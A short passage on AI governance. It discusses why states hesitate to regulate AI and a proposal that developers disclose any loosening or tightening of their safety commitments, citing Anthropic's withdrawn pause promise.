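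Governments have their own reasons to hesitate over regulating AI. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) observes that most states outside the European Union have been wary of new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage. He also recalls the old dilemma that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do, but control has become expensive by the time the harm is obvious.

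Some useful rules would burden developers very little. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a safety commitment and say whether it loosens or tightens the rule. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, but not of the one that withdrew its promise to pause. With such a requirement, regulators and staff would find out about a weakened rule while they could still object, though the company would remain free to weaken it.
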